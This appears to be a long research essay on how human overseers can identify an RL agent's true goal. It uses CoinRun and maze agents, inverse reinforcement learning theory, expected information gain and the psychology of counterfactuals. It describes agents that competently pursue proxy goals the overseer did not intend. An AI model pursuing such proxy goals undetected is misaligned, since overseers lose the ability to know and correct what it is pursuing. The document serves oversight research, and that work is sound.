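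With the other explanations, good results for one goal can be misleading. People who saw reward forecasts recognized the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. For the other three goals, they were close to chance. People who read a description of the next action were right about the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, whatever the agent was doing, and "eat dots" in another 111. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent has a sensible goal. If so, an overseer may overlook a proxy goal that no person would pursue.

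Saliency maps misled people more consistently. For all four agents, the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought that the agent that tried to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the picture people consider important for a given goal differ from the parts a neural network uses. A person who sees highlighted dots will conclude that the agent is trying to eat them, but the network may use them for something else.

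People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% among "unconfident" answers to 60.3% among "very confident" ones (leaving aside five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right). With descriptions of the next action, only 20.8% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right, which is worse than guessing. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24% of those were right. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't reflect their accuracy either. They rated the videos and the descriptions of the next action almost equally, although accuracy differed by more than 24 percentage points. An overseer's report of having understood an agent is therefore weak evidence of actual understanding.

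The result supports watching an agent's behavior over time instead of studying a single decision. It does not show why the videos did better, because they differed from the other explanations in format as well as in the length of behavior they covered, and the reward forecasts also covered future steps but did much worse. Towers and colleagues also note that each person answered only four questions per explanation, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the agents were sometimes bad at pursuing their own goals.

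The study also did not test counterfactual rollouts. Its videos came from the agents' training, where each agent was rewarded for a different goal and so behaved differently. A video from CoinRun's training levels, by contrast, would show the agent running right and collecting the coin, and a viewer could reasonably answer that the coin was its goal.

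## Which rollouts can separate the candidate goals

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin, the wall and the right-hand side all lie in the same direction. An agent pursuing any of the three would behave the same way, so more rollouts from these levels would not show which goal it has. An overseer needs rollouts from a level where the goals lead to different behavior.

Most of the theory about which rollouts can separate candidate goals comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. In IRL, a machine usually observes a human expert to learn the expert's preferences. Here a human overseer observes a machine, but the same mathematics applies.

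### Why more ordinary behavior does not help

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behavior can fail to determine a reward function.

They call one of them representational unidentifiability, which means that different numbers can describe the same preferences. Suppose four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent with either set of rewards behaves the same in every possible environment, so no rollout can separate them, and an overseer has no reason to try. The constant reward also belongs to this category. An agent that values all states equally might do anything, including what the overseer saw, so no experiment can rule it out.

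Experimental unidentifiability, the kind that matters for diagnosis, occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some situations, but not in those observed so far. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations predict the same move from every square, so even complete knowledge of the agent's policy in this grid would not decide between them. Changing the walls can separate them. In one new layout, the agent's path shows that y has some value. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which also shows roughly how much y is worth compared with x.

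Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise from the same ambiguity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If the goals diverge strongly elsewhere, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. But it means that if the training levels don't lead the algorithm to favor agents that prefer the coin, they also can't show the overseer whether the agent prefers it.

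Sometimes a situation separates the goals, but the overseer can't tell which one the agent followed. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct by training on labels from a human engineer, who makes no mistakes during training. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" both fit the training data. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the engineer doesn't know which label is correct. Somebody else would have to plant the flaws and record them.

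### What an observer gains by choosing the situations

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter can find the rewards of $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. When the agent can either stay in one state or move to another, it chooses a state it values at least as much as the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each round halves the number of states that could be the best one. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which reveals the state's value.

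No overseer has this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated a weaker experimenter who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically off by more than 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. With 25 mazes, the largest error fell to 0.97 if the mazes were random and to 0.27 if the experimenter used the earlier results to choose each maze. In the second case, the experimenter picked the maze whose least helpful possible result would rule out the most remaining reward functions. The random mazes seemed to stop yielding new information after a while.

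*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) shows the same thing in a maze with three goal squares and some lava. An expert always goes to the nearest goal, so an observer who never changes the maze never learns about the other two. Three mazes chosen one after another, with two demonstrations in each, revealed all three goals and most of the lava, but three random mazes did not. Some random mazes may have no path to a goal, in which case they reveal nothing.

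Their further experiments had more mixed results. In a maze with continuous movement, they used the inferred rewards to train new agents and tested these in unseen mazes, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the expert 100. The agents scored 52 when all 50 demonstrations came from one maze, 53 when they were spread over randomly picked mazes, and 71 when the mazes were chosen deliberately. But in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, agents scored 16 with a single environment, 40 with randomly picked ones, and 35 with deliberately chosen ones. The difference between random and deliberate choice there was well within the margin of error. Together, the results support varying the situation more strongly than they support any particular way of choosing the variations.

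*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, from its behavior in sufficiently different environments. The proof applies to agents that favor better actions but keep some randomness.

These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, for one fixed reward in every environment the observer chooses. A trained network may instead become incompetent in an unfamiliar level, or pursue different goals in different contexts, as the cheese-seeking mouse did. The results also assume that the observer is a computer program that draws every valid conclusion from what it sees, so they show how much information rollouts can contain, and people may extract much less. An overseer may not need exact rewards, though. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up paper by Amin,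 Jiang and Singh, counts the tasks in which a learner surprises a person by acting worse than the person would have, which is closer to predicting behavior than to identifying a goal.

### Measuring what a rollout can reveal

Suppose the overseer runs the policy in a situation $\xi$ and sees the rollout $\tau$. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this rollout favors one candidate goal, $g_1$, over another, $g_2$:

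$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\tau\mid g_1,\xi)}{p(\tau\mid g_2,\xi)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of seeing this rollout if the agent pursues $g_1$, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if the agent pursues $g_2$. Multiplying the overseer's previous odds between the two goals by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. If $\Lambda=1$, the odds don't change, so the rollout doesn't help the overseer tell the two goals apart, however strange the agent's behavior looked.

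The likelihood ratio applies to a rollout that the overseer has already seen. To choose a situation beforehand, the overseer has to average over the rollouts that might occur. Let $G$ be the unknown goal and $p(g)$ the probability the overseer currently gives to candidate $g$. The overseer's uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(G)=-\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g).$$

Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The expected information gain of a situation is the uncertainty before the rollout minus the expected uncertainty after it:

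$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=H(G)-\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid\xi)\,H(G\mid\tau,\xi).$$

Here $p(\tau\mid\xi)=\sum_g p(g)\,p(\tau\mid g,\xi)$ is the probability of seeing $\tau$ given the overseer's current beliefs, and $H(G\mid\tau,\xi)$ is the uncertainty that would remain after seeing it. This is a standard quantity in the design of experiments, and *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) gives the general version. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to choose the starting position from which to watch an agent. They also write it in a form that shows its connection to the likelihood ratio:

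$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\sum_g p(g)\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid g,\xi)\,\log_2\frac{p(\tau\mid g,\xi)}{p(\tau\mid\xi)}.$$

The fraction compares one candidate's prediction with the average prediction of all candidates. If the candidates all predict the same behavior, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the situation has no diagnostic value.

The quantity depends on $p(g)$, so a rollout that teaches one overseer a lot may teach another nothing.

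*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, as long as the observer's hypotheses conflict about the right action somewhere, there is a state in which watching the expert has at least a certain expected information gain. But this guaranteed minimum is tiny, at most about 0.00001 bits with 100 states and four actions.

### Three candidates in CoinRun

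Suppose an overseer considers three goals for the CoinRun agent equally likely: seek the coin, move right, and go to the end wall. The overseer's initial uncertainty is $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits. Assume that each goal always leads to one path, and that a coin placed halfway sits on a ledge, where an agent running past won't touch it by accident. As in the real game, the level ends when the agent touches the coin.

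| Level | Seek the coin | Move right | Go to the end wall | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Takes the coin at the end | Takes the coin at the end | Takes the coin at the end | 0 bits |
| Passable end wall, coin in its usual place | Takes the coin at the end | Takes the coin at the end | Takes the coin at the end | 0 bits |
| Coin halfway | Takes the coin halfway | Runs to the wall and stays | Runs to the wall and stays | 0.918 bits |
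| Coin halfway, passable end wall | Takes the coin halfway | Runs through the wall | Stops at the wall | 1.585 bits |

With the coin halfway and a solid wall, there is a one-third chance that the agent takes the coin, which would leave no uncertainty. There is a two-thirds chance that it runs past, which would leave two equally likely goals, or 1 bit. The expected gain is therefore

$$1.585-\left(\tfrac13\cdot 0+\tfrac23\cdot 1\right)=0.918\ \text{bits}.$$

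This is an average of two very different results. In this example, seeing the agent take the coin would show which candidate goal it has and remove all 1.585 bits of uncertainty, even though the behavior looks unremarkable. Seeing it run past the coin looks alarming but removes only 0.585 bits, because the overseer learns that something is wrong and still has to choose between two proxies.

The passable wall alone doesn't help separate the goals, because the coin lies just in front of it and the level ends before any agent gets through. Once the coin is out of the way, the wall adds 0.667 bits and makes all three goals distinguishable. The real agent ran through it. An overseer who tested each alteration separately and discarded any that didn't help would have discarded the wall.

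### Adding a clumsy coin-seeker

An agent that runs past the coin may also be trying to reach it and failing. A fourth candidate is therefore a clumsy coin-seeker, which can walk to a coin but cannot jump onto the ledge. After failing, it keeps going right as it always did in training, and runs through the end wall if it can. With four equally likely candidates, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits.

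| Level | Gain about the four candidates | Gain about the goal alone | Candidates that may remain mixed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin halfway | 0.811 bits | 0.311 bits | Clumsy coin-seeker, move right, end wall |
| Coin halfway, passable end wall | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | Clumsy coin-seeker and move right |
| Coin behind the start | 1 bit | 1 bit | The two coin-seekers; move right and end wall |
| Coin behind the start, passable end wall | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | The two coin-seekers |

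In the levels with the coin behind the start, the coin lies on flat ground to the agent's left. Both coin-seekers turn left, and the other two agents run right. Each result has a probability of one half and leaves two candidates, so the gain is $2-1=1$ bit. This placement works because reaching the coin doesn't require the skill that the clumsy agent lacks. The clumsy agent's goal and its habit of running right also conflict from the first step, whereas they agree on the way to the ledge.

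The level with the coin halfway and a passable wall has a higher gain, 1.5 bits, but it can leave a worse ambiguity. An agent that runs through the wall may be pursuing a proxy or may just be bad at jumping, and these faults need different repairs. The third column of the table therefore counts the two coin-seekers as one goal with a probability of one half, which makes the initial uncertainty 1.5 bits. By this count, the level with the coin behind the start and a passable wall is clearly best, because it always identifies the goal. An overseer has to decide which distinctions matter before using expected information gain.

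In practice, placing the coin behind the start could also fail to separate the goals, because CoinRun levels run from left to right and an agent may never have learned to travel left for any distance. It might then run right even if it was seeking the coin. The overseer could test separately whether the agent can travel left, for instance in a level where the only way forward begins with a detour to the left.

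### Random behavior

Real agents rarely follow a single predictable path. In their mazes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object along the way about 20% of the time. They therefore counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of runs.

Suppose an agent seeking yellow things would reach a yellow gem before a red line 80% of the time, and an agent seeking lines would do so 20% of the time. One run in which the agent reaches the gem first has a likelihood ratio of $0.8/0.2=4$. It raises the probability of "yellow things" from 50% to 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the agent seeks lines. The expected information gain about the goal from a single run is only 0.278 bits. But the ratios of independent runs multiply. If the agent reaches the gem first in eight of ten runs, the combined ratio is $4^8/4^2=4{,}096$.

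The runs have to differ in their chance events, such as the layout of the maze, because replaying a deterministic policy in the same maze produces the same video. More runs also don't help if the situation can't separate the candidate goals. In an ordinary CoinRun level, for example, the likelihood ratio is still 1 after a thousand runs.

Unpredictable behavior is not necessarily informative either. One of Bajgar and colleagues' grids has a "jail" in the corner that an agent can never leave. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the agent picks among them at random. An earlier method, which chose starting positions where the agent's actions were hardest to predict, chose the jail every time and yielded no information. Choosing by expected information gain avoids the jail, because the agent would act at random there under every candidate reward. An overseer could make the same mistake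 as the earlier method by favoring levels where the agent does something different on each run.

Bajgar and colleagues also compared whole rollouts with single actions. One rollout was more informative than one action, although in one grid this advantage mostly disappeared because a few states held almost all the information. But when the total number of actions was the same (rollouts averaged 8.8 actions each), single actions from separately chosen states did better in both grids. A computer might thus learn more from many well-chosen moments than from a few long videos. This may not be true of people, since those who tried to identify the goals of the Ms. Pacman agents did much better with videos than with descriptions of the next action.

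### Several changes at once, and features that work together

In the CoinRun example, moving the coin and making the wall passable is better than either change alone, because each candidate goal would then lead the agent along a different path. Changing two things becomes a problem when either could have caused the result. Langosco and colleagues found that changing the image contrast made their agent incompetent, so if an overseer changes the contrast while also moving the coin and the agent gets stuck, the overseer can't tell whether it was pursuing the coin.

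In a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, each object keeps one feature of the yellow line from training and changes another. This test separates the goal "yellow things" from "lines" well. But it can't separate "yellow things" from "anything that isn't red", because both goals predict the gem and the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

Changing one feature at a time makes the cause easier to identify, but it can miss features that work together. For example, an agent might approach anything that is yellow or a line. If the overseer paints a yellow line red, or replaces it with a yellow gem, the agent still approaches. Neither color nor shape seems to matter, although the agent would ignore a red gem. Another agent might approach only objects that are both yellow and a line. The overseer can see that both features matter by starting from a yellow line, but not by starting from a red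 gem, because changing either feature of the gem alone has no effect.

Something like this may have happened with real agents. Many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line had no strong preference between a red line and a green one. This suggests they had learned to detect the yellow line through both the red and the green channel. Such an agent could still see the target if only one of the two colors were removed.

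A complete test requires trying every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, whereas changing one feature at a time requires only 11 situations, including the original.

Brown and Young's results suggest that combinations of features mattered little to the 298 agents they tested in mazes with two objects. They used 276 different pairs of objects and ran 100 episodes per pair. Their best model of the agents' preferences gave each color and each shape a value and added these up. It predicted behavior better than a model that also had terms for combinations of features. However, the best model also had a component that the other lacked, which captured how training on one feature can change the value of others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combination terms. Brown and Young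 also caution that simple addition may not work where goals have a more complicated structure.

In their data, a graded score for each object fitted the agents' behavior better than a single goal did. For agents trained without distracting objects, scores estimated from some pairs of objects correctly predicted, in about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The right entry for such an agent on an overseer's list of goals would be a ranking rather than a single object, and one choice between two objects reveals only a small part of that ranking.

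### When the true proxy is not on the list

So far, the candidate goals have always included the true one. If they don't, the same calculations can make an overseer confident in a wrong goal.

Suppose an overseer believes that the maze agent seeks either yellow things or lines, but the agent actually detects its target through the green channel. A pure red line contains no green, so the agent cannot detect it against a black background, though it can easily detect the yellow gem. If the agent reaches the gem first in eight of ten runs, the probabilities used above give odds of 4,096 to 1 in favor of "yellow things", a probability of 99.98%. Ten more runs with the same result raise the odds to about 17 million to 1, making the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

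Now the overseer paints the line green. Many of the real agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem, so suppose this agent reaches the line first in eight of ten runs. Over all twenty runs, the agent has reached each object first ten times, and the odds are back to 1 to 1. Yet both candidate goals are almost certainly wrong. An agent that sought yellow things would reach the green line first at least eight times in ten only about once in 12,800 attempts, and an agent that sought lines would be just as unlikely to produce the earlier results with the red line. An overseer who looked only at the odds would miss this and do more runs to choose between the two goals, because the likelihood ratio only compares them with each other. The overseer also needs to check whether the leading candidate predicts the agent's behavior well.

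Statisticians call this problem model misspecification. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (2023) notes that when no candidate is true, Bayesian updating still favors the one whose predictions are closest to the actual behavior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a result and the probability the candidate gives it. The favored candidate can still be far from the truth.

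A missing candidate also distorts the choice of what to test next. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), expected information gain can favor experiments that look very informative under the assumed model but turn out not to be. Suppose the CoinRun agent heads for the furthest point it can reach, a goal that is not among the candidates. In the level with an expected gain of 1.585 bits, it runs through the wall, and the overseer concludes with certainty that its goal is to move right. Every further level then has an expected gain of 0, so the overseer stops testing, even though a level where the furthest point lies to the left would expose the mistake.

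That paper addresses this by choosing the experiment that works best under the worst deviation from the assumed model. It has to limit how large the deviation can be, because otherwise every experiment would reveal nothing in the worst case. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) instead proposes a separate measure, Expected Discriminatory Information, which favors experiments that would detect a faulty model.

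An overseer can do something simpler and reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the three CoinRun goals each get 30% and "something else" gets 10%, and assume that an unknown goal would produce each of the three possible results equally often. After the agent runs through the wall, the probability of "move right" is

$$\frac{0.3\cdot 1}{0.3\cdot 1+0.1\cdot\frac13}=0.9.$$

The other 10% of the probability is still on "something else", so further tests are useful. If "move right" then correctly predicts the result in another level with three possible outcomes, the probability of "something else" falls to about 3.6%. The exact numbers depend on a guess about how an unknown goal would behave, but some doubt remains after one rollout.

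Changing one feature at a time can help overseers discover a goal they hadn't considered, because it doesn't require a list of candidates. Some agents chose the yellow gem over a red line but switched to the line once it was green. An agent seeking yellow things should have kept choosing the gem, and an agent seeking lines should have already chosen the red one. The choice between color and shape had therefore left out something that affected the agents' behavior.

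However, it did not show what the agents were pursuing. What looks like one change to a person can also be several changes to the agent. Replacing pure red with pure green removes the line from one color channel and adds it to another. Moving a coin changes its distance from the start, from the wall and from the agent's usual path.

Even the explanation by color channel was incomplete. Across 100 agents, the preference between the red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in the preference between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests that it used the green channel, yet it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think it may have learned the shape and also had a weaker preference for green. Nobody would have found this ranking without testing a green line, and overseers who change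 one feature at a time still have to think of which features to change.

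## Which counterfactuals people imagine unprompted

An overseer who has to invent alterations can only test the ones that come to mind. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied which alternatives people think of, mostly by telling them about accidents and disappointments and asking how things could have gone differently. The answers follow fairly regular patterns, several of which would probably lead an overseer away from the most informative rollouts.

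### Undoing an accident

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people answer many questions about what could happen, or could have happened, by running a kind of mental simulation. The more easily the simulation produces an outcome, the more likely the outcome seems, or the closer it seems to have come to happening.

To find out which changes to an event people easily imagine, Kahneman and Tversky told students about Mr. Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at an intersection. Jones had braked hard for an amber light, although he could easily have driven through, and the truck hit him as he set off again. In one version, he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early. The students completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might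 have.

| First change people mentioned | Unusual route | Unusual departure time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The departure time | 2 | 16 |
| What Jones did at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The counts add up to slightly more than the 62 and 61 students that Kahneman and Tversky report.)

Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 replaced the unusual choice with the usual one. Kahneman and Tversky call this a downhill change, because removing something surprising takes little mental effort, like skiing downhill. An uphill change adds something unlikely, and people rarely made one. A horizontal change replaces one arbitrary value with another that is just as likely. Nobody made this kind of change, such as writing that Jones would have survived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds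 earlier.

The preference for downhill changes doesn't explain all the answers in the table. More than half changed neither the route nor the time, and 33 changed what Jones did at the light, although the story described braking like this as his habit.

People also tend to change whatever they are focusing on. In another version, the teenager was named Tom and had grabbed the car keys after a quarrel at home. When students answered as Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by imagining that the keys had not been on the table. Only 28% of those who answered as Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all.

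If overseers think the same way, they will miss useful tests. Suppose an overseer sees the CoinRun agent run past a coin in the middle of a level. The downhill change is to put the coin back at the end. This undoes the failure but restores an ordinary level, which can't separate the candidate goals. Making the end wall passable, which did separate two of them, is an uphill change, because walls in the game are normally solid. Horizontal changes, such as moving the cheese from one arbitrary square to another, can matter too. An overseer could discover only by making such changes that the cheese-seeking mouse's choices depended on three distances.

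### What people find easy to change

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, built a more general account on these results. They argue that people often judge how normal an event is only after it has happened. The event brings to mind similar memories and imagined alternatives, and it seems abnormal if alternatives that differ from it come to mind easily. Some features are more mutable than others, meaning that people more readily imagine them being different. Exceptions are more mutable than routines, and Kahneman and Miller suggest several other tendencies:

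- **Effects change more easily than causes.** People saw a list of ten weightlifters in which the last entry broke the pattern, with either the lifter's body weight or the weight lifted much too high for the other. Of those who corrected one number, 86% changed the weight lifted.
- **The main character changes more easily than the background.** In one story, Helen pulls out to pass a truck and finds herself heading straight for an oncoming car, but they don't collide. Most people explained this by something Helen did, although the other driver could have acted just as well.
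- **Later things change more easily than earlier ones.** When asked to replace one letter in the pair XF, most people replaced the second.
- **Improvements come more easily than deteriorations.** When people could change one card to reverse the result of a card game, most strengthened the losing hand instead of weakening the winning one.

Readers of such stories also tend to change things a character could control, such as a decision to stop somewhere, more often than things outside the character's control.

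When someone watches an agent, these tendencies mostly lead to the same kind of counterfactual. The agent is the main character, its behavior is the effect, and its final moves are the most recent events, so the overseer might imagine the agent doing something better near the end ("if it had jumped for the coin") before imagining a different level. A tool such as COViz can show the outcome of a different action, but people who saw only such videos were poor at judging an agent's priorities.

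Psychologists call the preference for undoing exceptions the exceptionality effect, and the evidence for it is strong in one respect and weaker in another. Kahneman and Miller asked who would be more upset after an accident, a man on his regular route or a man on a route he took only for a change of scenery, and 82% of participants chose the second man. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the question with 342 Americans and got 81%. In a similar story about two drivers robbed by hitchhikers, 92% expected more regret from the driver who almost never picked anyone up.

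But these questions draw attention to the difference between two people by presenting them side by side. Kutscher and Feldman also ran two experiments in which each participant read about only one man, shot during a robbery at either his regular store or a different one. The choice of store had standardized effects on regret of 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 counts as medium, compared with 1.58 for the car accident and 3.12 for the hitchhikers. It had no significant effect on how much compensation people awarded, although an earlier study had found one. The smaller effects are the better guide for an overseer who watches one failed rollout at a time, since that is closer to reading a single story. Regret is also only indirect evidence of which alternatives people had in mind.

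### Thoughts that nobody asked for

When people produce counterfactuals spontaneously, rather than in response to a prompt such as "If only...", they alter normal events as often as exceptional ones. The exceptionality effect may therefore describe how people respond when asked for alternatives better than it describes what they imagine unprompted.

*Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016) reports that people reflecting on a past event spontaneously offer about twice as many causal explanations as thoughts about how it could have gone otherwise. An unprompted overseer may therefore explain a puzzling rollout ("it was avoiding the enemy") without thinking of a level that would test the explanation.

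How much people focus on controllable events also depends on whose failure it is. People who have just failed a task mostly imagine changing things they could not control. Byrne gives the example "Things would have been better for me if the allocated time were longer." When such people think about their next attempt, they tend to mention things they can control, such as concentrating harder.

Changing the wording of the request can remove most of this difference. Of people who had just failed a 15-second puzzle and completed the sentence "Things would have been better for me if...", only 15% first mentioned something they could have controlled. Of those asked instead for changes that would help them on a similar puzzle, 72% did. People were evidently able to think of useful alternatives but rarely did so unless asked. It might similarly help to ask overseers which change would reveal the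 agent's goal instead of how the failure could have been avoided.

### From accidents to agents

All of these findings concern people, either story characters or the participants themselves. None of the experiments asked participants to alter a trained agent's situation, and the results apply to such agents only under certain conditions.

To undo an exception, an overseer has to know what is normal for the agent. Someone who has watched many CoinRun training levels will see a coin in the middle of a level as the exception and might imagine moving it back. Someone who has only played similar games may find nothing odd about the coin, see the agent's indifference to it as the exception, and might imagine the agent turning around.

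The results on controllable events also leave open whether overseers would change what the agent controls or what they control themselves, because the events in the stories were controlled by the character. An overseer who thinks of the agent as a character may imagine it acting differently, while one who thinks like an experimenter may imagine changing the level, which the experimenter controls.

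The findings about one's own failures seem most relevant to people with a stake in the agent, such as the engineer who trained it. The engineer might say that the agent would have succeeded with more training. Even if that's true, it doesn't suggest a rollout that would identify the agent's goal. An outside auditor is probably more like someone reading about another person's failure.

A person completing "If only..." looks for a change that would have prevented a bad outcome, whereas an overseer needs one that makes the candidate goals predict different behavior. Still, the pilot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that people watching machines also leave out important changes.

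### Which alternatives come first

*Memory Modeling of Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Aka and colleagues, 2024) treats imagining alternatives as a search through memory. In the first of its six experiments, 59 people named the last fruit or vegetable they had eaten and then listed ten others they could have eaten instead. A week earlier, they had rated 188 fruits and vegetables on how much they would like to eat each one and how likely they were to eat it.

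The model gives the probability $P_{ij}$ that a person who has just named item $i$ will name item $j$ next:

$$P_{ij}\propto \exp\big(\beta_D D_j+\beta_L L_j+\beta_F F_j+\beta_T S_{jT}+\beta_P S_{ij}\big).$$

Here $D_j$ is how desirable item $j$ is, $L_j$ is how likely the person is to eat it, and $F_j$ is how common its name is in English (on a logarithmic scale). $S_{jT}$ is its similarity to the food the person actually ate, and $S_{ij}$ is its similarity to the item named just before. All five variables are standardized, so the weights $\beta$ are roughly comparable.

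Likely and desirable foods came to mind more often and tended to come earlier. For the first item, likelihood had the largest weight (1.66). For later items, how common the word was had the largest weight (0.92), followed by likelihood (0.72) and desirability (0.42). Similarity to the previous item had a small effect (0.12), so people tended to name related foods in succession. Similarity to the food actually eaten had no clear effect once the model included the other variables. Desirability is hard to separate from likelihood here because their average ratings were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.96).

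In the second experiment, some people listed five alternatives and others listed 20. The average likelihood rating was 86.4 out of 100 for the short lists and 82.9 for the long ones, and desirability fell by a similar amount. Across all participants, the short lists contained 65 different foods and the long ones 113. Longer lists therefore included less obvious alternatives, although the average ratings fell only slightly.

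This task is easier than inventing a test for an agent, because everyone knows many fruits and vegetables and can name them in a word. The participants were also required to produce alternatives, so they didn't think of them spontaneously. If people search for candidate goals in the same way, an overseer would first think of goals that seem likely, sensible and easy to name, such as "coin" or "wall". The overseer would think of a goal such as losing a life as quickly as possible late or never. Asking overseers to list many candidates before choosing a rollout would be an easy way to find some of the less obvious ones.

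### Testing a guess

Once people have a guess, they have to choose cases to test it on. In the best-known experiment on this, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. These sets also followed the actual rule, which was "any three increasing numbers", and most participants confidently announced a wrong rule before finding the right one. Testing a set such as 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that the numbers didn't have to go up by two.

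In their 1987 analysis, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha call a test positive if it uses a case that fits the guess, and negative if it uses one that doesn't. A positive test can still refute the guess, so choosing one doesn't mean trying to be proved right, though people often describe a preference for positive tests as a bias toward confirming one's beliefs. Which kind of test is better depends on how the guess relates to the truth.

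Let $H$ be the set of situations in which the overseer expects some behavior, and $T$ the set in which it actually occurs. For a situation drawn at random, a positive test refutes the guess with probability $P(\text{not }T\mid H)$, and a negative test with probability $P(T\mid \text{not }H)$. Suppose that $H$ and $T$ are equally common, each with probability $p$, and overlap only partly. The part of $H$ outside $T$ then has the same probability, $q$, as the part of $T$ outside $H$, so

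$$P(\text{not }T\mid H)=\frac{q}{p},\qquad P(T\mid\text{not }H)=\frac{q}{1-p}.$$

When the overseer's guess covers the same share of objects as the agent approaches, and that share is below half, a positive test (trying an object the guess covers) is more likely to refute a wrong guess than a negative test (trying one it doesn't cover). For example, if the agent approaches 10% of objects and the guess also covers 10%, but only half of those are objects the agent approaches, a positive test refutes the guess half of the time and a negative test about 6% of the time. Positive testing is therefore sensible when the behavior is rare and the guess has roughly the right breadth.

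Positive tests, which check only cases where the overseer expects the behavior, can't expose a guess that is too narrow, as in Wason's task. Suppose an overseer thinks that a maze agent approaches yellow things, but it actually approaches anything that shows up in the green channel. The agent will approach every yellow object, so every positive test will fit the guess. To find the mistake, the overseer has to test something the agent would ignore if the guess were right, such as a green line.

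When a guess about the agent's goal is too broad, only positive tests can refute it. In CoinRun, "the agent goes for the coin, wherever it is" is such a guess, and moving the coin is a positive test of it. The new position has to be unfamiliar to the agent, because levels with the coin at the end are also positive tests, and the agent passes all of them.

### Rules that AI researchers wrote

*Beyond Value*, by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, studies which checks people with AI training write for a game-playing agent. In the game, Tug-of-War, two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the opponent's bases. The agent plans by using neural networks to predict what will happen over its next two moves. Users write rules that these predictions should never break, and a program searches the predictions for violations. For example, bases can't regain health,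 but in one match, 26,540 of the agent's 103,520 predicted transitions showed the enemy's top base gaining a non-trivial amount of health.

Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning got a 30-minute tutorial, then spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could. They wrote 126, of which 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were mistaken. About two thirds of the 110 usable rules differed from the examples the students had received, and some were of kinds the researchers had not considered.

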